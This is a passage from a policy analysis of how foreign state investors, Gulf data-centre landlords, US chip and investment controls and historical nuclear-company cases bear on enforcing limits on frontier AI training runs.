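Economists disagree about whether common owners soften competition. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) studied US airlines, several of which shared large investment managers as main shareholders. They compared fares on routes where the competing airlines' shareholders overlapped to different degrees, and estimated that common ownership raised fares by about 3% to 7%. They also examined BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival fund manager, which changed the overlap for reasons that had little to do with air fares.

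Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) replied in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*. The earlier study's measure of common ownership combines shareholder overlap with each airline's share of the route. Dennis and colleagues found that the market shares, not the ownership, produced the link with fares. This is a serious objection, because an airline's market share and its fares affect each other, so a link between them is weak evidence about shareholders' influence.

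#### Why MGX could not act on its interest

Even if Azar and colleagues are right about airlines, their result would not easily apply to AI developers. In the usual theory, managers consider a rival's profits to the extent that shareholders with influence over them also own the rival. The airlines' common owners were among their largest voting shareholders, and no founder could outvote them. Anthropic's founders and Musk, however, can outvote MGX. Musk also owns no part of OpenAI, so he has no financial reason to compete less aggressively with it.

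An investor with stakes in several developers would also have legal trouble if it tried to slow them down together. The Clayton Act generally stops the same person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies, and American antitrust officials also apply this rule when two different people represent the same investor on those boards. In November 2024, Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce output. The investment managers denied it, but in 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. A fund that privately urged Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX to train smaller models would risk a similar lawsuit.

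MGX would face less antitrust risk if it asked the government to limit all three. American antitrust law generally does not punish companies for asking the government for a rule, even one that reduces competition. Whether MGX would want such a rule depends on whether its developers' savings on training would exceed their lost sales plus its data centres' lost rent.

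## Could restrained work continue in a shareholder's country?

A developer could continue restrained work in the UAE, and perhaps later in Saudi Arabia, whether or not either country owned its shares, because both are building large data centres for American AI companies. Work could also be diverted if an investor passed on technical knowledge, the firm or its staff moved, or a fund put its money into a developer that had accepted no limit. On most of these routes, a landlord, customer or employer could help as much as a shareholder could.

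### Stargate UAE

In May 2025, the American and Emirati presidents attended the launch of a planned 5-gigawatt (GW) data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 leads the project with American partners. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, will cost about $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). OpenAI's first American Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, is planned at a similar size, about 1.2 GW.

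Khazna, G42's data-centre company, has finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts (MW) and is starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported their completion on 8 December. That is a little later than the third quarter, when Mubadala's chief executive had promised this capacity, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). An Nvidia GB300 chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, so 200 MW could run roughly 100,000 of them.

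G42 pays for the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. The partners have not clearly said who will own the chips. Sheikh Tahnoon is therefore linked to OpenAI as a landlord through G42 and as a shareholder through MGX.

Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. That suggests OpenAI will use it mainly to run models for customers, but its chips can also train models.

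The war with Iran has made Abu Dhabi a riskier place for a valuable training run. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. According to The Straits Times, officials now expect to spread the rest of the campus across the country and may put parts of it underground. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

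### Humain and xAI

Humain and xAI announced in November 2025 that they would jointly develop more than 500 MW of computing in Saudi Arabia. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI about three months later, so it was planning to host xAI's computing before it was known to be a shareholder.

Neither company appears to have announced that the site is running. In October 2026, Humain added 84 MW to its plans with Nvidia, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The customer could be xAI or one of several other American companies.

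Humain's other projects are at an early stage too. With the Saudi developer DataVolt, it has begun building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). In November, a Saudi state infrastructure fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) breaks this down into $293 million for chips that would use about 25 MW and $373 million for grid connections that could eventually supply 1 GW.

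Humain may have trouble finding enough customers, according to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). A data center company with a gigawatt of grid capacity and few customers would have a strong reason to welcome a restrained American developer, whoever owned the developer's shares. Humain already rents to companies without such a shareholder connection. The first customer for its Neom campus is Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, according to *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (Arab News, 2026).

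| | Stargate UAE | Humain and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Planned size | 1 GW | More than 500 MW |
| Status, December 2026 | Buildings for 200 MW finished | Announced; apparently not running |
| Owner of the buildings | G42 | Not clearly stated; probably Humain |
| Owner of the chips | Not clearly stated | Not clearly stated; Humain has export approval |
| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle | Not clearly stated |
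| US licence for advanced chips | Not needed by G42, OpenAI or Oracle | Needed |
| Shareholding | MGX owns part of OpenAI | Humain owns part of SpaceX, xAI's parent |

### Which chips need a licence?

The United States can regulate Nvidia's chips abroad even though a Taiwanese company makes them, because its export rules also cover foreign products made with certain American technology. In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. At 2 kilowatts per chip, each company's full allowance would use about 70 MW.

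Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but the department did not publish them, so another government can't check whether they cover what the buyers may train. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommended publishing the requirements.

The July 2026 rule that freed G42 and its subsidiary Core42 from chip licences in the UAE also freed Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. As published in the Federal Register, the rule exempts a shipment only if the recipient and every end user have approval, and the UAE government's approval does not extend to state-owned companies. The rule does not limit the size of the models approved companies may train, so OpenAI could import chips to Abu Dhabi for a training run of any size.

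The list of approved companies does not follow Emirati shareholdings either. MGX owns shares in Anthropic, which is not on the list, while Apple and Meta are on it without any known investment from MGX. In return for access to chips, the UAE repeated a promise to match its AI projects at home with investments in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

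Licences had let American officials object to individual sales. A former Commerce official said the new arrangement left no room for that debate within the administration (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment, so Humain still needs licences, as would xAI if it imported its own chips there.

### Remote access and installed chips

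A company can use a chip in Abu Dhabi from an office in Beijing. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule covers this by basing licence requirements on who uses a data centre as well as where it is. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

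Morrison Foerster put the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model. The rule also applies if an owner transfers installed chips or starts renting them to such a customer.

A Chinese company can't avoid American chip controls by buying through an office in Dubai. Wise (2026), in *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, explains that the licence requirement depends on where a company is headquartered, even when it operates elsewhere.

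The United States could probably write a similar rule to enforce restraint, barring anyone from using American chips abroad for a training run above an agreed size. It would bind an Emirati developer as well as an American one.

Enforcement would be harder, because American officials can't enter a data centre in Abu Dhabi or remove its chips without the UAE's consent. The Commerce Department posts an export control officer in the UAE, but that officer depends on local cooperation, and the chips would keep working if the UAE refused it. The US government could punish an American operator at home, but its main threat against an Emirati owner would be to withhold the next shipment, spare parts and software support.

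The November rule relies on the same threat. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers must get a licence within 90 days or they will "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster called some of the department's claims about these existing arrangements contestable.

For now, that threat is strong in the UAE. The two finished buildings can supply 200 MW of a planned 5 GW, so Abu Dhabi still needs American chips for the other 96%. The threat would weaken as the campus filled up, or if Chinese chips became a good enough substitute.

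### Microsoft's stake in G42

One investment came with security duties that could make diversion harder. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to invest $1.5 billion in G42 (Varma, *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*). Microsoft received a minority stake, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. Under American pressure, it had already said it would sell its Chinese investments and remove Chinese equipment.

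The two companies also signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. It appears to be mainly a contract between the companies, despite its name, though they negotiated it with both governments and gave both governments assurances to back it. It covers security, compliance with export controls, responsible use of AI and checks on customers. The companies have not published the full text. Smith told Reuters in 2024 that Microsoft could take G42 to arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises.

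The shares gave Microsoft a board seat from which to watch G42's plans, but G42 accepted the duties because it wanted American chips and models. It could have accepted the same conditions simply as a customer. Commerce later attached security and reporting conditions to Humain's chips without any American company buying a stake in Humain.

The arrangement would be only a partial model for restraint. As far as outsiders can tell, its terms cover Chinese access and misuse but don't limit the size of training runs. It also relies on Microsoft to act against one of its own cloud customers. A rival government would probably want an inspector with less to lose from a dispute.

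### What could an investor pass on?

An investor could help most by supplying a copy of a model's weights, which would let another company skip most of the restrained work. But shares don't entitle their holders to the weights, and CFIUS can keep technical information from an investor with a board seat.

Parties that own no shares can get closer to the technology than shareholders do. An operator that runs a model in Abu Dhabi has to put the model's weights on servers there, and the landlord's staff may have physical access to the building. A customer can train its own model on another model's answers. Another employer can hire the engineers who know which methods worked.

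Anyone can also start from a model whose weights its developer has already published. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an official British and American test of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the leading American models completed 28.5. Because a Gulf laboratory can download Kimi K3, an investor's private knowledge would be worth much only if it helped close that gap.

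American law offers limited protection against a transfer of model weights. The Commerce Department has dropped its export classification for weights, though it could still send a developer a letter like Lutnick's. That letter worked because Anthropic ran the models itself and could cut off foreign users. An Emirati company with its own copy of the weights could keep using it after such a letter.

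### Could the firm or its staff move?

No foreign shareholder could make Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceX move abroad, because none controls any of these companies. A fund could offer to pay for a move, but a government without shares could do the same. The firm would also have to leave most of its computers behind, and its home state might try to stop it, as China did after Manus moved to Singapore.

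Staff could leave more easily. An engineer could resign from Anthropic and join a laboratory in Abu Dhabi, and the salary would influence that decision more than whether MGX owned Anthropic shares. The United States could apply a limit to its own citizens abroad, as the chemical weapons treaty requires its members to do, but many researchers at American developers are not American citizens.

One Gulf company may be moving toward the United States. G42 must reapply for its chip approval unless it becomes American by April 2027. In July 2026, it was considering selling shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). If G42 reincorporated in the United States, a limit on American companies would also cover it.

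### Moving the money

A Gulf or Asian fund could respond to an American limit by financing a developer elsewhere, whether or not it owned shares in an American one. MGX could raise at least $20 billion for this by selling its Anthropic stake, but any other fund with $20 billion could make the same investment. If MGX kept its Anthropic shares, it would have a reason not to finance a rival, because the shares would lose value if the rival overtook Anthropic.

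Money alone would not be enough either. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and that the cost of staying at the frontier multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. A new developer in a third country would still need chips, most likely American ones.

#### The October 2026 proposal

The United States already restricts some investment by its own citizens, residents and companies in Chinese AI. The current rules took effect in January 2025. They generally ban investments in Chinese developers of AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, and require investors to report deals involving systems trained with between 10^23 and 10^25. The rules set lower limits for systems trained on biological data and treat military and surveillance uses separately. The Treasury received about 100 notifications on chips and AI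 in the first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026).

On 22 October 2026, the Treasury proposed dropping the computing thresholds and banning American investment in any AI system in the countries it covers. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) says the ban would include agent software, robots, drones and self-driving vehicles. Investors could still make some related deals, such as those involving the connections between chips in powerful computers, as long as they reported them, unless the company or an affiliate was on certain government blacklists.

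The US Treasury's proposed outbound investment rule covers China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, according to *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026). It would not undo past investments, and the Treasury must issue the final rule by 13 March 2027. The ban could also cover a company elsewhere if a Chinese person could direct its management or if it did most of its business in China. Rhodium Group connects the second test with Manus, because the Treasury had struggled to justify reviewing an American investment in Manus after the company moved.

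This leaves Gulf and Asian funds a great deal of freedom:

- MGX or GIC could buy shares in a Chinese developer, because neither is an American investor.
- An American fund could buy shares in an Emirati, Saudi or Singaporean developer, unless Chinese control or business brought it under the rule.
- An American executive at a foreign fund would face some limits. The executive could not knowingly direct a banned deal and would have to report a notifiable one.

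The current rules can also limit Americans who put money into a foreign fund knowing that it will probably invest in restricted Chinese technology, so MGX's North American clients have reason to ask what it plans to buy.

Washington's control over chips may restrain Gulf investment more than the Treasury rule does. The Straits Times reported that the UAE agreed in 2025 to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology. But the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority bought shares in the Chinese developer MiniMax in January 2026. Either the promise did not cover the fund's passive investments, or the United States chose not to object.

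The outbound rules would also be aimed at the wrong countries if the United States and China agreed on a limit. Diversion would then happen in countries outside the agreement, but the Treasury does not propose to restrict American investment in AI in the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Singapore. Congress would probably have to change the law before the Treasury could do so.

### A fifth of the chips in Abu Dhabi

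Whether a cap stops diversion depends mainly on what it applies to. Take an invented American developer with 500,000 chips, of which 400,000 are in the United States and 100,000 are in an Abu Dhabi data centre that it rents. The United States alone caps each training run at 10^26 operations, and the UAE sets no limit. If each chip does 10^15 useful operations per second, roughly what a GB300 might manage in a large training run, the Abu Dhabi chips together do 10^20. They would reach the cap in

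10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

In 90 days, they could complete a run nearly eight times the size of the cap. All 500,000 chips together could complete one about 39 times the cap.

A territorial cap would apply only to training in the United States. The developer could legally move its largest run to Abu Dhabi and use its American chips for customers and smaller experiments. Its largest 90-day run would shrink from 39 times the cap to eight times, a reduction of 80% instead of the 97% that the United States had promised. A longer run would reduce the loss further, and in 450 days the Abu Dhabi chips could match what the whole fleet could do in 90.

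A cap that applied to the American developer wherever it operated would make the Abu Dhabi run illegal too. The US government could enforce the cap against the parent company at home, but it would have to make the parent responsible for its foreign subsidiaries, since the UAE could treat a subsidiary incorporated there as Emirati. Even then, the landlord could rent the same 100,000 chips to an Emirati developer that the cap did not cover.

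A cap that applied wherever the chips were would also cover that developer, by statute in the United States and through export conditions abroad. But these 100,000 chips are already in Abu Dhabi. If the United States exported them without a training limit, it would now have to negotiate one or threaten to withhold later shipments.

| Training run | Territory | Firm | American chips |
|---|---|---|---|
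| American developer in the United States | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| American developer in Abu Dhabi, on American chips | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Emirati developer in Abu Dhabi, on American chips | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Emirati developer in Abu Dhabi, on Chinese chips | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The answers in the table would be the same whether MGX owned none, 2% or 20% of the American developer. Shares could still affect how much the UAE wanted the run to go ahead, but rent would probably matter more. OpenAI's 2025 contract with Oracle, reportedly worth $300 billion over five years for 4.5 GW, works out at about $13 billion a year per gigawatt. At that price, a landlord supplying both the buildings and the chips would earn about $2.7 billion a year from 200 MW. A fund with 2% of the developer would gain that much only if the run raised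 the developer's value by about $133 billion.

A Gulf state can be landlord, customer and investor at once. OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services while funds in the region were reportedly discussing a share of a new financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). G42 would still have two finished buildings to fill even if MGX sold all its OpenAI shares.

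## What happened when foreign states held stakes in nuclear and defence firms?

Iran once owned shares in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company in France, and in ThyssenKrupp, a German steel and engineering group. The shares never let Iran direct either company or obtain Eurodif's technology, but France spent twelve years in a dispute with Iran, and ThyssenKrupp paid far more than the market price to reduce Iran's stake. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany jointly set up another enrichment company, Urenco. The most damaging leak of technology was from Urenco to Pakistan, which owned no part of the company.

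| | Eurodif | Urenco | ThyssenKrupp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign stake | Iran: 10%, held indirectly | Equal thirds for the three partner countries | Iran: 7.79% until May 2003 |
| Rights | At first, a tenth of the uranium | By treaty, a veto for each government | A seat on the supervisory board |
| Could the home state still act? | Yes; France withheld the uranium | At home, yes; exports needed all three governments | Germany did not need to; the United States acted |
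| Main cost | A long dispute over a $1 billion loan | Slower decisions | About €250 million above the market price |

### Iran's tenth of Eurodif

Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel enriched to 3% to 5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. The same technology can produce both reactor fuel and bomb material, so governments guard it closely.

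Eurodif was founded in 1973 to build one plant in southern France and supply the countries that paid for it. Belgium and Spain each owned 11%, Italy 25% and France 28%, according to a report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*. The other 25% belonged to Sofidif, a holding company that was 60% French and 40% Iranian. Iran therefore had a 10% economic interest in Eurodif (40% of 25%), but probably no voting power. Unless a side agreement gave Iran a say, France's majority in Sofidif let it cast Sofidif's votes as well as its own, 53% in all.

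Iran's more valuable rights came from contracts. The French Court of Cassation's *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989) describes the agreements of February 1975, in which Iran promised to lend $1 billion to France's Atomic Energy Commission and the French state guaranteed repayment. Iran also gained the right to a tenth of the plant's enriched uranium. In 1977 it paid another $180 million for future enrichment, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*.

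Iran had no right to the technology. The foreign partners financed the plant and bought its output, but France ran it under French law. Arms Control Today points out that this arrangement reduced the risk of a partner diverting technology or uranium, but left the partners without information they needed to judge Eurodif's investments.

#### Twelve years over a loan

After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government abandoned the nuclear programme, stopped buying enriched uranium and stopped paying what it owed. Eurodif and Sofidif started arbitration to recover their losses. They also persuaded a Paris court to freeze up to nine billion francs that France owed Iran under the loan.

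Iran argued that state immunity prevented the French companies from seizing the money it had invested. A Paris appeal court agreed in 1982, but the French Court of Cassation overturned the ruling in 1984 and confirmed the freeze in 1989. The court held that a state loses immunity when it has committed the money to a commercial activity and the claim arises from that activity.

France accepted that it owed Iran the $1 billion. But it claimed that Iran owed it $14 billion, of which $9 billion was for uranium Iran had refused to take and $5 billion for a broken reactor contract, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. Meanwhile, pro-Iranian groups were holding French hostages in Lebanon. French officials hoped that Iran would help free them once the two countries settled the loan, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan*.

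France repaid the loan in stages. Iran's news agency said France paid $330 million in November 1986 (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1986). A year later, just after the two governments had apparently agreed to let each other's embassy staff go home, a French spokesman hinted at a second payment (MEES, *France Hints at Second Repayment of Eurodif Loan*, 1987). France had repaid $630 million by September 1989, according to MEES's *France and Iran to Resume Financial Negotiations* (1989). The timing suggests France was partly paying for Iranian cooperation on other matters, although it owed the money anyway.

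In July 1991, the French and Iranian foreign ministers were about to sign a final agreement when Iran asked for enriched uranium, according to French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. France refused, saying the supply contract had expired in 1990. Under the settlement at the end of 1991, Iran received $1.6 billion for the loan and interest. French firms also received compensation, partly from an export insurer.

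Iran kept its shares but never received any uranium from Eurodif. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) confirmed that the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to technology and no right to uranium. Sofidif only sat on Eurodif's supervisory board and passed on dividends.

Iran also stopped receiving dividends from its stake in Eurodif. In December 2006, the UN Security Council ordered states to freeze the funds of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Less than seven weeks later, the French prime minister issued a decree that let officials block the payments. Iran's shareholding thus did not prevent France from carrying out an international obligation at Iran's expense. This was an easy test, though, because the freeze cost Eurodif nothing.

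Most of the $1.6 billion was money France had borrowed, plus interest, so it was not what France paid for overriding a shareholder. The dispute may also have done less direct harm. Arms Control Today reports that Iran treats France's refusal as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable, and uses it to argue for enriching uranium at home. But Iran had started a secret centrifuge programme in the mid-1980s, years before that refusal, so Eurodif can explain only part of its decision to enrich.

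### Urenco and the Treaty of Almelo

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970 to develop the gas centrifuge together. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move outward. It uses far less electricity than Eurodif's method of forcing the gas through porous barriers, and a small centrifuge plant is easier to hide.

The *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1971) entitled each country, or companies it chose, to an equal share of the business. Today the British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and two German energy companies, E.ON and RWE, own the rest.

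A joint committee supervises the company. Each government has one representative and one vote, and every decision must be unanimous. Among other things, the committee decides on:

- sending information or equipment from the project outside the three countries, or licensing others to use the technology there;
- who may own the company, and any later change;
- where to build major plants;
- security rules and safeguards.

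The committee can also give Urenco binding orders. Its power comes from the treaty rather than from shares, so Germany has a veto even though private companies own the German third of the company. Urenco's *Annual Report 2022* explains that shareholder agreements define the owners' role, while the treaty defines the governments' role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

The treaty also bars the governments themselves from exploiting centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. A government that wants to start new commercial research must first offer it to the joint company, and may proceed alone only if the company does not accept within four months. Without these rules, a government that lost an argument in the committee could have built a national rival to Urenco.

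Article VI comes closest to a restraint commitment. It requires the governments to ensure that the technology does not help any state without nuclear weapons, including the Netherlands and Germany, to acquire them. They must also ensure that Urenco does not produce weapons-grade uranium for bombs. There is no public sign that Urenco has ever done so, which shows that states can restrain a company with several foreign owners for more than fifty years. But Urenco gave up very little, because its customers run power stations and do not need weapons-grade uranium, whereas a frontier developer would have to give up models it expected to sell.

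#### Admitting France and the United States

The unanimity rule makes exports easy to block and new partnerships slow to arrange. In November 2003, the French nuclear company Areva agreed to buy half of Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which makes Urenco's centrifuges. The deal needed a new treaty with France. The four governments signed it in Cardiff in July 2005, and it took effect a year later. European competition officials also had to approve the deal, so the treaty was not the only cause of delay.

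The *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2007), known as the Cardiff treaty, set up a second committee, with France as a member, to supervise ETC. This committee also decides unanimously and must approve any change in the company's control. The treaty requires each government to ensure that no present or future shareholder, direct or indirect, gains access to classified information because of its shares. Because the rule applies to every shareholder, officials can enforce it without knowing who owns the company.

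The United States agreed to similar conditions for centrifuge plants on its territory. It signed an agreement in 1992 that covers Urenco's plant in New Mexico, and another in 2011 for later plants. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations* (2012) contains the text of the 2011 agreement, which allows imported ETC technology to leave the United States only for one of the four European partners. People from outside the five countries may not see certain secret data from the American plants unless all five governments agree in writing.

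### How Pakistan obtained the designs

In 1972, a Dutch engineering firm called FDO hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. FDO was a subcontractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco. Under the partnership's rules, nobody from outside the three partner countries could see confidential information without the joint committee's express agreement. The Dutch authorities never asked for that agreement, as Norman Lamont, a junior British energy minister, told Parliament in December 1979 (Hansard 1979).

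*Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, reports that Khan worked on secret Urenco documents because of a misunderstanding, though he was cleared only for a lower level. He spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge, took documents home, and asked colleagues to photograph drawings.

The Dutch removed Khan from centrifuge work in 1975 because of security concerns, and he returned to Pakistan that year. They did not tell the joint committee that he had left, and reported the breach only long afterwards. Britain asked for a full report in April 1979, after press coverage. Lamont said the Dutch had still not satisfactorily explained their silence. Tam Dalyell, the member of Parliament who had raised the matter, guessed that they were silent because they were embarrassed.

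The delay probably helped Pakistan, which bought 6,200 steel tubes, as well as inverters that could control the speed of centrifuge motors. Britain did not control exports of such inverters until November 1978. Dalyell argued that British officials would have recognised the purpose of the purchases sooner if the Dutch had warned them about Khan.

A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons, and prosecutors did not try again (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). In 2004, Dutch officials confirmed that the technology had apparently also reached Libya and North Korea (Los Angeles Times, *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*). It had spread to Iran too (Burr, *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology*), which therefore got designs that came from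 a company in which it had no shares, though it got no technology from the company it partly owned.

The rule on foreign nationals could have stopped Khan if the Dutch had applied it, but screening Urenco's shareholders could not have, because Pakistan was not one of them. The joint committee concluded in 1979 that its rules were adequate in principle and that security depended on applying them thoroughly. Each government was responsible for applying them on its own territory, so Britain and Germany had to rely on the Dutch to maintain security in the Netherlands and to report any failure. After the affair, the committee required all three countries to report regularly on how they monitored compliance.

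### ThyssenKrupp and the American 5% rule

Iran bought into the German steelmaker Krupp in 1974, when it had a great deal of oil money to invest. It paid about $400 million for a quarter of the firm, according to a 2016 Deutsche Welle report quoted by OpenSanctions. Krupp later merged with Thyssen, and by early 2003 Iran's state investment company owned 7.79% of the combined group. An Iranian deputy minister, Mohamad-Mehdi Navab-Motlagh, sat on its supervisory board, the body that appoints and oversees a German company's managers.

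The US government pressed ThyssenKrupp to reduce this stake. A Department of Defense rule barred defence contracts with any company in which a government on the American list of terrorism sponsors had a "significant interest", unless the defense secretary granted a waiver. A stake of 5% counted as significant. According to MEED's *ThyssenKrupp in forced Iran share buy-back* (2003), the Pentagon told the company after the September 2001 attacks to cut Iran's stake below that level or be blacklisted. ThyssenKrupp earned between a fifth and a quarter of its revenue in the United States.

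On 19 May 2003, ThyssenKrupp (2003) announced that it had bought back 16.9 million shares from Iran, or 3.29% of the company, for about €406 million. The purchase left Iran with 4.5%. The company relied on a German law that lets a firm buy its own shares to avert serious and imminent harm.

ThyssenKrupp paid Iran about €24 a share. The shares fell by just over 6% on the day of the announcement, to as little as €8.73 (Tattersall, 2003), which implies an earlier price of about €9.30. At that price the block was worth about €157 million, so the company paid roughly €250 million more than the market value. Iran could demand so much because the American threat was to ThyssenKrupp's business, so the company and its other shareholders would suffer most of the damage if Iran refused to sell.

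ThyssenKrupp later recovered part of the money because its share price rose. ThyssenKrupp (2005) reported that it had sold the last 15.3 million of the shares at €17.44 each. It lost about €100 million on those shares, not counting the cost of holding them for two and a half years.

The American rule also counted a director's post, or influence over the choice of directors, as a significant interest, so reducing the stake was not enough. In December 2004, ThyssenKrupp left Navab-Motlagh off its list of candidates for the supervisory board. German newspapers reported that this was an American condition for public contracts (DW, *Iran to Leave ThyssenKrupp's Board*, 2004). The head of Iran's investment company promised to fight the decision at the shareholders' meeting and ruled out selling the remaining shares soon because their price was rising (Al Bawaba, *Despite crisis*, 2004).

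Iran's remaining shares did not give it much influence over ThyssenKrupp's business. Iran would have strongly wanted to stop the company from building submarines for Israel, but Deutsche Welle reported in 2016 that Iran was still a shareholder when ThyssenKrupp was to build them.

The United States changed ThyssenKrupp's ownership by threatening to withhold contracts, although it was neither the company's home state nor a shareholder. Germany did not have to give an order. The *Disclosure of Ownership or Control by the Government of a Country* (2022) clause keeps the 5% threshold for American defence contractors. None of the Gulf or Asian states with known investments in American AI developers is on the terrorism list, so the clause does not affect their shares.

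### How far the cases apply to AI

Iran had stronger formal rights in Eurodif and ThyssenKrupp than most foreign funds have in AI developers. It had a contract for a tenth of Eurodif's uranium, and it held 7.79% of ThyssenKrupp and a seat on its board. MGX has perhaps 3% of Anthropic and no board seat, so if Iran could not steer ThyssenKrupp, MGX is unlikely to steer Anthropic.

Eurodif is more relevant to the other business a shareholder state may do with a developer than to the shareholding itself, because France's trouble came from a loan and a supply contract. In Abu Dhabi, G42 is building the data centre that OpenAI will operate, and a broken lease could start a similar dispute even if MGX owned no OpenAI shares.

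Supervising owners the way Urenco's committee does would be much harder at a listed developer. The committee has to approve a handful of known owners, who rarely change, whereas Anthropic's owners change every trading day and many can stay unnamed. Lamont said the committee normally met about four times a year, so Washington's 18-day controls on Anthropic's models could have started and ended between two meetings.

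Buying out an unwanted shareholder would also cost far more. ThyssenKrupp paid about 2.6 times the market price, and at that multiple MGX's Anthropic stake, worth at least $20 billion, would cost more than $50 billion. A government could avoid that premium by ordering the fund to sell, but CFIUS has no power over small passive stakes.

A foreign government can copy the American tactic only if the developer needs access to that government's market. Washington could pressure Mistral this way if Mistral depended on American customers. Beijing has much less leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not offer their models in China.

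These cases may also make foreign shareholders look weaker than they are, because successful private pressure leaves few records. None of the three governments tried to stop a company from doing its most profitable work, as a limit on AI training might. In a separate case, Germany did this when it closed nuclear plants that Vattenfall partly owned, and the foreign owner fought for nine years.

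## How could a commitment be written to allow for foreign owners?

A restraint commitment could allow for foreign owners mainly by covering every developer and every large group of chips within a state's reach, whoever owns the shares. Countries that host developers' computers would also have to make promises. Most other tools, such as taking away foreign shareholders' votes or giving the government a golden share, solve smaller problems.

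### What existing texts cover

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full restraint treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that AI far smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a size that at least 50 models had passed by mid-2025. Each state promises "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the limit.

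The MIRI draft has no clause on shareholders, but two of its provisions are relevant to them. One forbids member states to assist prohibited research by "funding" or "hosting" it. If the UAE joined, it could not pay for such research through a state fund, though the wording does not clearly cover a private investor such as SoftBank. The other allows only member states to "own or operate AI chips" that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A non-member's fund could still own shares in an American developer, because the developer, not its shareholders, owns the chips.

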